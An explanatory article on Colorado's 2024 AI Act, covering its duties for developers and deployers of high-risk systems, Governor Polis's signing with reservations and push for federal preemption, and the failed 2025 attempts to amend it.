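# Governor Jared Polis and the Colorado AI Act: signing, delay and replacement

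## What would the 2024 Colorado AI Act have required?

The Colorado AI Act was a state law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people, such as whom to hire, lend to or accept as a tenant. It was the first broad law of its kind in any US state. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, signed it with reservations on May 17, 2024. Legislators set it to take effect on February 1, 2026, then delayed it to June 30, 2026. A replacement became law in May 2026, so no company ever had to comply with the 2024 act. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page describes the replacement as a repeal and reenactment with new requirements.

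In a podcast episode, Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), the privacy lawyer David Stauss, who worked on the act, called it an algorithm discrimination law. Its sponsor, State Senator Robert Rodriguez, called it "basically a disclosure and transparency bill" with risk assessments attached. Both descriptions fit, because the act would have given companies a general duty to guard against discrimination by their AI systems, and most of its text sets out the documents, notices and reviews they would have used to carry out that duty.

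### The systems and decisions it covered

The act centers on consequential decisions. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defines these as decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident gets something in one of eight areas, or on its cost or terms. The areas are education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

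An AI system is high-risk if, when deployed, it makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor is anything an AI system generates that assists in the decision and could alter its outcome, even if it isn't the main reason for the decision. If a loan officer reads an AI-generated score and then decides for herself, the scoring system is still high-risk as long as the score could have changed her decision.

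The definition excludes systems intended for a narrow procedural task. It also excludes systems that only look for patterns in past decisions, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. A longer list of exclusions includes calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters, video games and chatbots whose use policy forbids discriminatory or harmful content. But the definition still covers any of these that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one, so the list excludes almost nothing that the main definition had not already excluded.

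The scope of "substantial factor" was uncertain from the start. In September 2024 the attorney general's office asked in the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for Colorado’s Anti-Discrimination in AI Act* (2024) whether the public found the term clear enough. State bodies also disagreed about what counted as AI. The Judicial Department assumed that the act covered any work done inside an electronic system rather than by a human, and estimated its first-year cost at $673,957 and 7.6 full-time positions. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) was based on a narrower reading and did not include this cost.

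The act defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic, such as age, race, sex, disability, religion, national origin, reproductive health, veteran status or limited proficiency in English. Because the definition covered impact as well as treatment, a tool could discriminate without anyone intending it. The word "unlawful" tied the definition to existing discrimination law. Companies could still test their own systems for bias, or use AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity, without falling under the definition.

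The act would have placed duties on developers and deployers of AI systems. A developer was a person or business operating in Colorado that built an AI system or deliberately changed one in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer was a person or business operating in the state that used a high-risk system. A bank that bought and used a lending model would have been a deployer, and if it reworked the model enough to create such a risk, it would have been a developer too. Legislative Council Staff expected that state agencies that built or used AI systems would also have to comply.

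### What developers owed

A developer of a high-risk system would have had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from the system's intended and contracted uses. Because "reasonable care" is a flexible legal standard, legislators added a presumption. If a developer had met the act's specific requirements and any rules the attorney general added, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

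Most of those specific requirements concerned information for the buyer. The developer had to supply:

- a statement of the system's reasonably foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- high-level summaries of the type of training data, and the system's known limitations and discrimination risks;
- an account of how the developer had evaluated the system, checked its data sources for bias and tried to reduce the risks;
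- instructions on how a person should use and monitor the system, and whatever else the deployer needed for its own assessment.

The developer also had to post a statement, on its website or in a public inventory, summarizing the types of high-risk system it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination. It had 90 days to disclose the risks to the attorney general and every known deployer if its own testing showed that a system in use had caused algorithmic discrimination or probably had, or if a deployer sent a credible report that it had. Developers did not have to reveal trade secrets or information that would create a security risk.

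### What deployers owed

Deployers would have had the same duty of reasonable care as developers and benefited from the same kind of presumption. They would also have had more obligations, since they dealt with the people the decisions affected.

The act would have required a deployer to have a risk management policy and program that specified the staff, principles and procedures for finding and reducing discrimination risks. The deployer would have had to review the program regularly over the system's life. The program would also have had to be reasonable given the deployer's size, the sensitivity of its data and a recognized standard. The act names two such standards, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, a federal agency) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

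Deployers would also have had to complete a written impact assessment for each high-risk system, or for a set of comparable systems, at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment would have described the system's purpose, its data inputs and outputs, its performance, its discrimination risks and what the deployer had done about them. Deployers would have had to keep these records for at least three years after they last used the system. They would also have had to conduct a separate annual review to check that the system was not causing discrimination.

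The act would have required deployers to list on their websites the types of high-risk system they used, explain how they managed the risks, and detail the information they collected. Before a system contributed to a consequential decision about a person, the deployer would have had to tell that person about its use, describe the system in plain language, state its purpose and the nature of the decision, and give contact details. The notice would also have had to mention any right the person had under Colorado's privacy law to opt out of automated profiling.

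If a decision went against the person, the deployer would also have had to state the principal reasons, including how and how much the AI system had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The deployer would have had to let the person correct wrong personal data and to offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. No appeal would have been required if it was not in the person's best interest, for instance because delay might endanger a life.

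A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination would have had to notify the attorney general without unreasonable delay and within 90 days.

One duty was not limited to high-risk systems. Any company offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers, such as a customer-service chatbot, would have had to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

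### Exemptions and enforcement

A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessments with their annual review, and the website statement if it met four conditions. It could not train the system on its own data, and the system's continued learning had to draw on data from other sources. The deployer also had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed and pass on to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. The requirements for reasonable care, the notices, the explanation and appeal, and the 90-day report still applied.

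The act included exemptions for some regulated industries. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks and credit unions examined by regulators whose AI guidance was at least as strict as the act and required regular audits for discrimination. The act did not cover systems approved by federal agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. Anyone relying on one of these exemptions had to prove that it applied.

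Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and private individuals could not sue under it. The final fiscal note also mentions district attorneys, but the signed text gives them no enforcement power. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which carries a civil penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is elderly. An earlier law had raised those maximums from $2,000 and $10,000, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* summary. The penalty statute, as published by FindLaw, counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction, so the total penalty for a widespread failure could be very high.

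The act gave a company a defense if it found and fixed the violation itself, through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 or with an equivalent. Rodriguez thought these terms were mild. Responding to the industry's objections, he told Regulatory Oversight that the bill was "really asking them to try". The defense gave companies a reason to look for problems, but it did little for those that had not already built a compliance program around a recognized standard.

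### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a Denver logistics company with 400 employees buys a résumé-screening tool from a software vendor. Two hundred Coloradans apply for a dispatcher job. The tool ranks them, a recruiter reads the top 30 applications, and a woman ranked 140th gets a rejection email.

The tool is a high-risk system because a low rank kept her application from being read, even though a recruiter picks the person to hire. The vendor is the developer and the logistics company is the deployer.

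The vendor would have owed her reasonable care, but nearly all its paperwork would have gone to the employer. To assess the tool properly, the employer would have needed to know, for example, that the vendor had trained it on the résumés of past hires, and whether tests had shown lower scores for older applicants or people with limited English. If another customer later made a credible report that the tool had discriminated against older applicants, the vendor would have had 90 days to alert the attorney general and all its known customers, including this employer.

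An employer that used an AI system to rank job applicants would have needed a risk management program and a current impact assessment before relying on the ranking. It would also have had to tell an applicant, before the decision, that an AI system would play a substantial part in it. If it rejected her, it would have had to give her the principal reasons and explain how the ranking contributed. If the explanation showed that the tool had misread her dates of employment and recorded a four-year gap, she could have corrected the dates and appealed to a human reviewer. The act did not entitle her to the job, and it set no deadline for the appeal or standard for deciding it.

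She would have had a harder time finding out whether the tool discriminated. The explanation would have covered her own case, but detecting a pattern of discrimination requires comparing many applicants. The employer's impact assessment might have included that comparison, but she, unlike the attorney general, could not have demanded it. That would have left her to complain to the attorney general or sue under existing discrimination law, which the act did not change. In such a lawsuit, the employer could not have relied on the act's presumption of reasonable care.

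If the employer had sent none of the 200 applicants the required notice, the maximum penalty for that failure alone would have been $4 million, or $20,000 per applicant. With 30 employees instead of 400, the employer would not have needed the risk program or the impact assessment if it met the other conditions, but it would still have had to give her the notice, the reasons, the correction and the appeal.

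### How the bill passed

Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the Senate majority leader, worked on data privacy before he turned to AI. He sponsored Colorado's consumer privacy law in 2021, and through that work he got to know James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut. Both joined the steering committee of a bipartisan working group in which dozens of state legislators studied AI and tried to agree on common definitions, hoping to spare companies a different law in every state. Some of the definitions, by Rodriguez's account, came from the European Union's AI Act. Rodriguez's bill "borrowed heavily" from Maroney's, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, and TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reported that the two men had worked to make their bills identical.

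Connecticut was supposed to move in parallel. Its Senate passed Maroney's bill 24 to 12 on a party-line vote, with the same duty of reasonable care at its center. CT Mirror reported that Microsoft and IBM favored the bill, that Google had moved from opposed to neutral, and that the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, opposed it. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, worried that it would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier, as Newsday (2024) reported. He threatened a veto, and the bill died on May 7, 2024, without a vote in the Connecticut House. (Connecticut did enact an AI law two years later, a multi-part one aimed at several specific uses, according to a law-firm alert, *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026).)

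That left Rodriguez to either drop his bill or go ahead alone. The Polis administration and others urged him to settle for a task force, while the attorney general's office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

Rodriguez had already made major concessions. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have taken effect in July 2025, let district attorneys enforce it, required documentation from developers of general-purpose AI models and made companies label AI-generated content. "This bill started with a much broader scope of technologies being contemplated", Rodriguez told the Senate on May 3. But some amendments widened the bill. The first draft covered only systems that someone had specifically developed and marketed, or substantially modified, for consequential decisions, and it required the AI's output to be a "key factor" in a human's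 decision. The signed act covered any system used for such decisions, and the output only had to be capable of altering the outcome.

The legislature passed the bill in four weeks. LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records its introduction on April 10, a 3–2 committee vote on April 24 and a first Senate vote of 23 to 11 on May 3. On May 8, the last day of the session, the House passed an amended version 41 to 22, with about half a dozen Democrats joining most Republicans against it. The Senate accepted the changes and passed the bill again the same day, 28 to 7. The bill reached Polis on May 13.

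## Why did Polis sign the law with reservations and ask Congress to act?

When the bill reached Polis on May 13, 2024, he could sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature. The legislature had adjourned five days earlier, so a veto would almost certainly have killed the bill for the year. His administration had wanted a task force instead, and The Colorado Sun (2024) reported speculation at the Capitol that he might veto it.

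Polis was willing to use the veto. On May 17, the day he signed the AI bill, he vetoed six others, on subjects from construction wages to school ventilation, according to his press release, reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Colo. Gov. Polis Takes Action on Bills* (2024). The release lists the AI bill among those he signed "administratively", without the ceremony he gave six other bills. He could have let it become law unsigned, which would have had the same legal effect and kept his name off it.

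The late start date persuaded him to sign. Earlier that month he told reporters that the delay would leave "ample time for any improvements", and he wrote in the signing letter that the bill's guardrails, limitations and long timeline were adequate for him to sign. He also got a study of AI and bias, which another bill that session assigned to an existing legislative task force, enlarged from 15 to 17 members. In practice, he was choosing whether the state would study the subject before or after passing a law.

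### The requests for a veto

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on May 7, a day before the final votes. It complained that legislators had rushed the bill and that nobody had first identified the gaps in existing law. It also predicted that compliance costs would push small businesses away from AI tools. The letter cites a forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but does not estimate what the bill would cost.

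Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, asked for a veto on May 10. It wanted Colorado to strengthen its existing civil rights statutes, which apply whether or not a computer is involved. It also warned that companies would have to disclose their training data on their websites, but this overstated what the bill required in their public statements. The Consumer Technology Association wanted a veto too, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado enacts first-in-the-nation comprehensive AI guardrails* (2024).

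The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, sent a letter the day before Polis signed. It correctly pointed out that rejected applicants could not know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them, so they could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse". But an appeal open only to people who could prove discrimination would have been of little use to applicants who could not see how the system worked.

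Businesses were divided over the law. Workday, a human resources software company, congratulated Polis on signing it but agreed that it needed work. Consumer Reports praised the signing and asked legislators to strengthen the act before it took effect. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun that the bill was as good as he could hope for, given its origins in "model legislation written by an HR tech company". Workday said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado.

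### What Polis argued in the signing letter

Polis thanked the sponsors for trying to prevent discrimination but objected that the law "creates a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers", with narrow exceptions for small deployers, as quoted in Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*. "All" overstates the law's reach, since most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems, though its complexity is harder to dispute. Scherer, by contrast, thought the small-business exemption "way too broad". It spared many small deployers the heaviest paperwork but did not cover small developers.

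Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law* cites an estimate, published by the American Enterprise Institute, of about $20,000 per company in first-year compliance costs under a similar California law aimed at larger businesses. A company with 400 employees could easily absorb that expense, but a startup with four would notice it, especially if several states each imposed their own version of the law.

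His second objection was that the law might harm an industry that was producing important technology in Colorado. He presented this only as a concern, and he asked that any later amendments rest on "evidence based findings", in a passage of the letter quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider. A week after the signing, the American Financial Services Association and 15 other organizations wrote to endorse his concerns (AFSA, 2024). They warned that companies might decide against locating or investing in the state but, like Polis, did not estimate the loss.

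Polis also argued that a patchwork of state laws could "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market". A company selling one hiring tool nationwide might have to meet a different definition of discrimination and write a different notice in each state. Rodriguez shared this worry, which is why he and Maroney had kept their bills identical. The AFSA letter called that a "valiant attempt" but complained that Colorado companies had to follow Connecticut's amendments to learn which changes would be made to Colorado's bill a week or two later.

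After Connecticut's bill died, Colorado was the only state with extra rules of this kind. Companies had no conflicting state laws to reconcile, but they could avoid Colorado's rules by staying out of the state. Ruthie Barko of the industry group TechNet feared that Colorado would become an island of regulation, TSS Colorado reported.

### Discrimination without intent

Polis's most specific legal objection was that the bill regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent", whereas laws against discrimination, he wrote, usually prohibit intentional conduct. He urged legislators to reexamine this approach before the act took effect.

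This is only partly right as a description of American law. Public Justice's *Disparate Impact* explains that lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral-looking rule that falls harder on a protected group. Disparate impact does not require proof of intent. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), Congress wrote them into the employment statute in 1991, and the Court confirmed them for housing in 2015. So in at least two of the act's eight areas, companies could already be liable for discrimination they had not intended.

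Suppose a résumé-screening tool passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's pass rate is half the men's, well below the four-fifths that federal agencies have used as a rule of thumb for spotting a problem. The women would not have to prove that the employer wanted to exclude them. Once they show the disparity, the employer would have to show that the tool measures something the job requires. Even if it does, the women can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective method with a smaller disparity.

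Polis's account describes the Constitution more accurately than it describes these statutes. According to *The Constitutionalization of Disparate Impact*, government action with a racially disparate impact is constitutional unless a discriminatory purpose motivated it. But that rule applies to governments, and most of the companies subject to the Colorado act were private.

The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination further weakens Polis's objection because it includes the word "unlawful." On the natural reading, a disparity counted only if another law already prohibited it. The act also required reasonable care, so a company that had taken such care would not have broken it merely because its system produced an unlawful disparity.

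Part of the objection still holds. The act covered areas such as legal services, and characteristics such as limited English proficiency, where the law on unintended impact is less settled than it is for race or sex in hiring, so a company could reasonably have been unsure which disparities were unlawful. The attorney general could also have penalized a company for lacking an impact assessment even if its system had treated everyone fairly, but that is an objection to regulating preparation, not results. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* conflates the two objections. It calls Polis's point about intent astute, then argues that regulators should focus on "actual algorithmic outputs and outcomes".

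### Polis's appeal to Congress

Polis preferred preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. He wrote that protecting consumers from discriminatory AI was "better considered and applied by the federal government", which could set the same rules for companies in every state. If Congress did not act, he wanted Colorado's legislators to work with stakeholders and send him a bill amending the law.

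A year later, in May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years, without setting a federal standard. Polis supported the moratorium, though his office would have preferred a shorter one. A spokeswoman said in KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* that he backed preemption "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out". His office told Reason Foundation that a patchwork of state laws would leave consumers worse off overall.

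The moratorium went further than Polis's 2024 signing letter, which asked for a federal rule to replace the state ones. It would have suspended the state rules before Congress wrote a replacement, and Congress might never have written one.

State Representative Brianna Titone, one of the 2024 act's main sponsors, called the proposal "crazy". She argued that states often try out policies that other states and the federal government later copy, and that they could not do that with AI if Congress stopped them from regulating it. Attorney General Phil Weiser joined 39 other state attorneys general in opposing the moratorium, although he favored delaying Colorado's own law. The office of US Senator John Hickenlooper predicted that the Senate would remove the moratorium from the budget bill, because Senate rules restrict that type of bill to budget matters. The Senate removed it in July 2025 by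 a vote of 99 to 1.

Polis chaired the National Governors Association at the time, but he was not speaking for governors generally. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Polis's unease about state AI bills was more widely shared than his wish for Congress to block them. Michael Richards of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce described governors as "treading cautiously". Connecticut's Ned Lamont said of AI regulation that "you shouldn't have one state doing it", and California's Gavin Newsom vetoed a major AI safety bill in September 2024.

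In December 2025 President Trump tried to restrain state AI regulation by executive order, citing Colorado's act as an example of what was wrong. He wrote that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a differential impact on protected groups, but he left out the word "unlawful", which limits the act's definition. He also threatened to withhold federal money from states that regulated AI themselves, and Weiser threatened to sue. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* reported that Polis still wanted a national framework but said he was encouraged that Colorado could get its law right with a new bill in 2026.

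US Senator Michael Bennet, then running to succeed Polis, called the order "a dangerous overreach of power". He wanted Congress to pass a bipartisan law, and said that until it did, "states must be allowed to develop common-sense frameworks" (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet Statement on President Trump’s Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws*, 2025). When Polis signed the 2024 act, its supporters had also argued that the state needed a law because there was no federal one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

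### Was it consistent to sign the law and seek its preemption?

Jon Caldara, president of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, thought Polis had simply failed to stand up to his party. His column in Complete Colorado, *Special session a chance to fix artificial intelligence mistake* (2025), opens by joking that Polis wrote much of it, because it quotes his signing letter at length. Caldara asked why a governor who saw these faults had signed the bill. The question is fair, because if separate state laws do the damage Polis described, the first one does some of that damage and gives other states a model to copy. Companies also had to start preparing for duties that the governor hoped Congress would override.

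In Polis's defense, a person can prefer a national rule and still think a state rule is better than none, as Bennet did. The act would not take effect for more than 20 months, which gave Congress time to override it and state legislators time to amend it before any company had to comply. Polis also hoped that signing it would prompt a national debate, and he repeated that hope in a joint letter with Rodriguez and Weiser that June.

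That makes the 2024 signing coherent, though Polis was optimistic about what Congress and the legislature would do with the time. His support for the moratorium is harder to defend, because it would have suspended protections he had signed into law without replacing them. Limiting the pause to "several years" would only have shortened that gap.

### His later decisions on technology bills

At a business event in May 2026, Polis said that Colorado is a state and "we don't set national policies", but that it could adopt measures California, Texas or New York already had, according to Route Fifty's *Polis tells Colorado lawmakers to go easy on tech regulations*.

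The chatbot law he signed on May 29, HB 26-1263, meets that test, since California and New York already regulated companion chatbots. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (Fox and Shah, 2026). Chatbots will have to remind minors regularly that they are talking to AI, and refer users who show suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Developers will also have to take steps against emotional dependence and sexually explicit content. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot, asked Polis to veto the bill because she thought it was too weak. She objected that it required protections only where "technically feasible", the Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* reported.

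Four days later he vetoed HB 26-1210, which would have banned companies from using personal data to set individual prices and wages. A ride-hailing company, for example, might offer two drivers different pay for the same trip. Polis objected that the bill would cover "any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount" and punish lower prices as well as higher ones, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026).

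The privacy group EPIC, which had testified for the bill, replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill exempted a long list of discounts. Polis had anticipated this argument and thought that a company offering a legitimate discount missing from the list could face enforcement under the Consumer Protection Act. His worry was reasonable, but such a ban could be written more narrowly. Maryland had just prohibited surveillance pricing in grocery stores when it raises what shoppers pay.

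The Colorado Sun's *Polis vetoes three progressive bills* (2026) reported that Polis also called the bill redundant because of the 2026 act he had just signed. This was his weaker argument, because the 2026 act requires companies to tell people when AI is used in consequential decisions, and telling a worker that an algorithm set her wage does not stop it from setting a lower one. The price of groceries is also not a consequential decision. Polis noted that a company could still be held accountable if its technology violated the state's anti-discrimination law, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing, wages* (2026), but much personalized pricing has nothing to do with a protected characteristic. State Representative Javier Mabrey, a sponsor, said the veto ignored the nearly 80% of Coloradans who supported a ban.

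The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked for this veto too, in a letter from Richards (*Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis*). Polis thought both the 2024 and 2026 bills were too broad, but he vetoed only the second. One likely reason is that in 2024 he had two more years to sign amendments. By June 2026 his last regular session was over, and he could not count on fixing a bill later.

He vetoed other technology bills on similar grounds. In 2025 he rejected a ban on rent-setting algorithms but said he might accept one that distinguished collusive from non-collusive uses of competitors' data, according to Denver7's *Reactions to Polis veto of rent setting algorithm ban vary*. In May 2026 he vetoed, for the second year running, a requirement that human drivers ride in autonomous commercial vehicles. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that his office had suggested limiting the requirement to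 cases such as school buses and hazardous cargo, but the bill's backers refused.

### Preemption in Congress in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law preempting state AI laws. The proposal closest to what Polis's office had described was a draft released on June 4, 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it included federal requirements, including twice-yearly audits of leading AI developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

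Even that draft might have left much of Colorado's approach in place. It would have preempted state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), but many of Colorado's rules concern how companies use AI to make decisions about people.

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on the most advanced AI systems, including a revised one from Trahan. The publication Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of them would override stronger state laws. EPIC maintains that no president or federal agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested each federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that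 Democratic gains in the November midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

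## Why did two years of pressure to amend the law produce only a delay?

Almost everyone who worked on the 2024 act wanted to change it, but businesses wanted fewer requirements and consumer and labor groups wanted more. Businesses also disagreed among themselves. Companies that used AI wanted to move the duties onto the companies that built it, and those companies refused. Postponing the start date was the only change legislators could pass without settling either dispute.

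### The promises of June 2024

Four weeks after Polis signed the act, about 200 technology executives and venture capitalists had complained to state officials about it, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Two of them, Brad Feld and David Cohen, had founded the startup program Techstars with Polis. On June 13, 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez replied with a joint letter that promised to revise the act. They said they would:

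- narrow the definition of AI systems to those with the highest risk;
- focus the rules on developers, not on smaller companies that use other firms' software;
- drop proactive disclosure and have the attorney general investigate after the fact;
- turn the consumer's right of appeal into a right to take a complaint to the attorney general;
- consider other ways to make Colorado welcoming to new technology, especially for young companies, while still preventing discrimination.

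The change to appeals would have hurt consumers the most. Instead of appealing to the employer, a rejected job applicant could only have asked the attorney general to investigate, and he might have declined.

Scherer, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said the changes would "completely neuter the law". He also objected that the officials had announced them before the state's AI task force, which included labor and consumer groups, had met. Dan Caruso, a telecom founder who signed the executives' letter, feared that a grocery store using AI to add up purchases might have to file reports, though the law would not have required this because adding up a bill is not a consequential decision. But Caruso had heard from confused investors as soon as the act became law, and their confusion could discourage investment even if they had misread it.

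Weiser's signature was a surprise because his office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails, and he was now promising to remove several of them. The office had taken a neutral position, however, at a House hearing on May 4, 2024, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024).

### What the task force could not settle

Rodriguez chaired the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force and Titone was its vice chair. Its members included business lobbyists, a union representative, consumer advocates and law professors. They met six times between August 2024 and January 2025 and sorted the proposed changes by how far apart the two sides were. The task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) reported apparent consensus on only "a handful of relatively minor proposed changes" and gave no examples.

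The two sides agreed that some other complaints were valid but did not agree on how to address them. These concerned which decisions should count as consequential, which systems to exempt, what developers should tell deployers and when impact assessments should be due. Some questions depended on others. For instance, the two sides could not redefine algorithmic discrimination until they knew what companies would have to do to prevent it.

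They firmly disagreed about the meaning of "substantial factor", the duty of care, the small-business exemption, trade secrets and the right of appeal. They also disagreed about whether companies should get a chance to fix violations before the attorney general acted. These questions determine which systems the act covers, what companies must do and what a person can do about a bad decision, so the task force had left most of the act in dispute.

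The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had set out their demands in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). They wanted companies to be responsible only for known risks of discrimination, because they found "reasonably foreseeable risks" too vague. The law would have covered housing decisions only if they concerned buying or renting a primary residence, and employment decisions only if they concerned hiring, promotion, firing or pay. The attorney general could have obtained developers' records only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation, and could not have added requirements through rulemaking. Any company that followed the statute would automatically have met its duty of care.

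The ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO and 11 other groups asked for nearly the opposite in their *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. They wanted the state to ban discriminatory systems outright, since discrimination law does not usually excuse a company because it was careful, and to let individuals and district attorneys sue. They also wanted companies to tell rejected people what they could have done to get a different decision, and to stop using any system whose decisions the companies could not explain that way.

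The coalition was especially worried that legislators would narrow the term "substantial factor". New York City had regulated hiring software only where it dominated the decision, which let employers avoid the rules by saying a human made the final choice. The groups cited research showing that companies had almost completely ignored the city's law. Applicants usually did not know that an employer used such software, so they could not challenge the employer's claim to be exempt.

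The groups also warned legislators against reopening old compromises. An early version of the bill let companies withhold anything "confidential or proprietary". The groups rejected this, and the final act protected only trade secrets. The business associations now wanted the broader wording back, and the groups said that if legislators revisited the clause, they would push to remove the exemption completely. The threat was credible because the Colorado AFL-CIO had testified against the bill in 2024.

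### Two failed bills in May 2025

Rodriguez and Titone introduced SB 25-318 on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. The bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *What's Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. It would also have delayed the most expensive duties until 2027, with more time for some companies depending on their size, and extended the small-business exemption from companies with fewer than 50 employees to those with fewer than 100.

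Companies still opposed the bill. Seth Sternberg, a technology executive on the task force, called it "a last minute, poorly executed patch", The Colorado Sun reported. Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association said a bank would have to notify a customer every time it blocked a suspicious payment. The bill exempted anti-fraud software except when it made consequential decisions, and it expanded those decisions to include denying someone a good or service. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO told the same committee that industry had received "90% of what they wanted".

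Weiser disliked the bill too. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he called it "inadequate" and recommended a one-year delay if legislators could not fix it in time. He suggested that deployers might only have to disclose their use of AI, while developers would do the impact assessments and startups would be exempt. He thought policing so many deployers would be "a massive enforcement challenge" for his office.

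At the hearing on May 5, Rodriguez planned to move the start date to April 14, 2026. Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, asked for a start at the end of 2026. Rodriguez asked her whether the bill was at least an improvement on the act. She replied that if her board had thought so, it would have sought amendments instead of opposing the bill. Rodriguez then asked the committee to kill the bill, and it voted 5 to 2 to do so.

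The association had turned down a bill that would have removed one of the act's main duties. Its opposition may have been sincere, since Waller's example shows that the bill also broadened parts of the act. But the association may also have expected a better offer later, and Rodriguez's decision left it with the original act and effective date.

Polis seemed unprepared for this. Later that day he wrote to legislators asking them to delay the act until January 2027. Weiser, Senator Michael Bennet, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed the letter. By then it was too late for a new bill to pass both chambers before the session ended on Wednesday.

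On Tuesday night, supporters of a delay tried to attach it to SB 25-322, an unrelated bill about the attorney general's office. Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025) attributes the amendment to Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, while Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) attributes it to the bill's House sponsor, Shannon Bird. The House had to give the bill preliminary approval by midnight to leave time for the final votes on Wednesday.

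House leaders limited the debate to an hour, starting at about 10:20 p.m. Titone proposed April 14, 2026, as a compromise and lost. The House approved the bill on a voice vote after 11:30, but it still had to approve a report on the evening's work, and members could propose amendments to that report. Majority Leader Monica Duran tried to block amendments and lost, 30 to 34. Because that motion failed, Titone was able to use up the remaining time by speaking on one amendment after another. At 11:59, House leaders ended the debate and the bill died.

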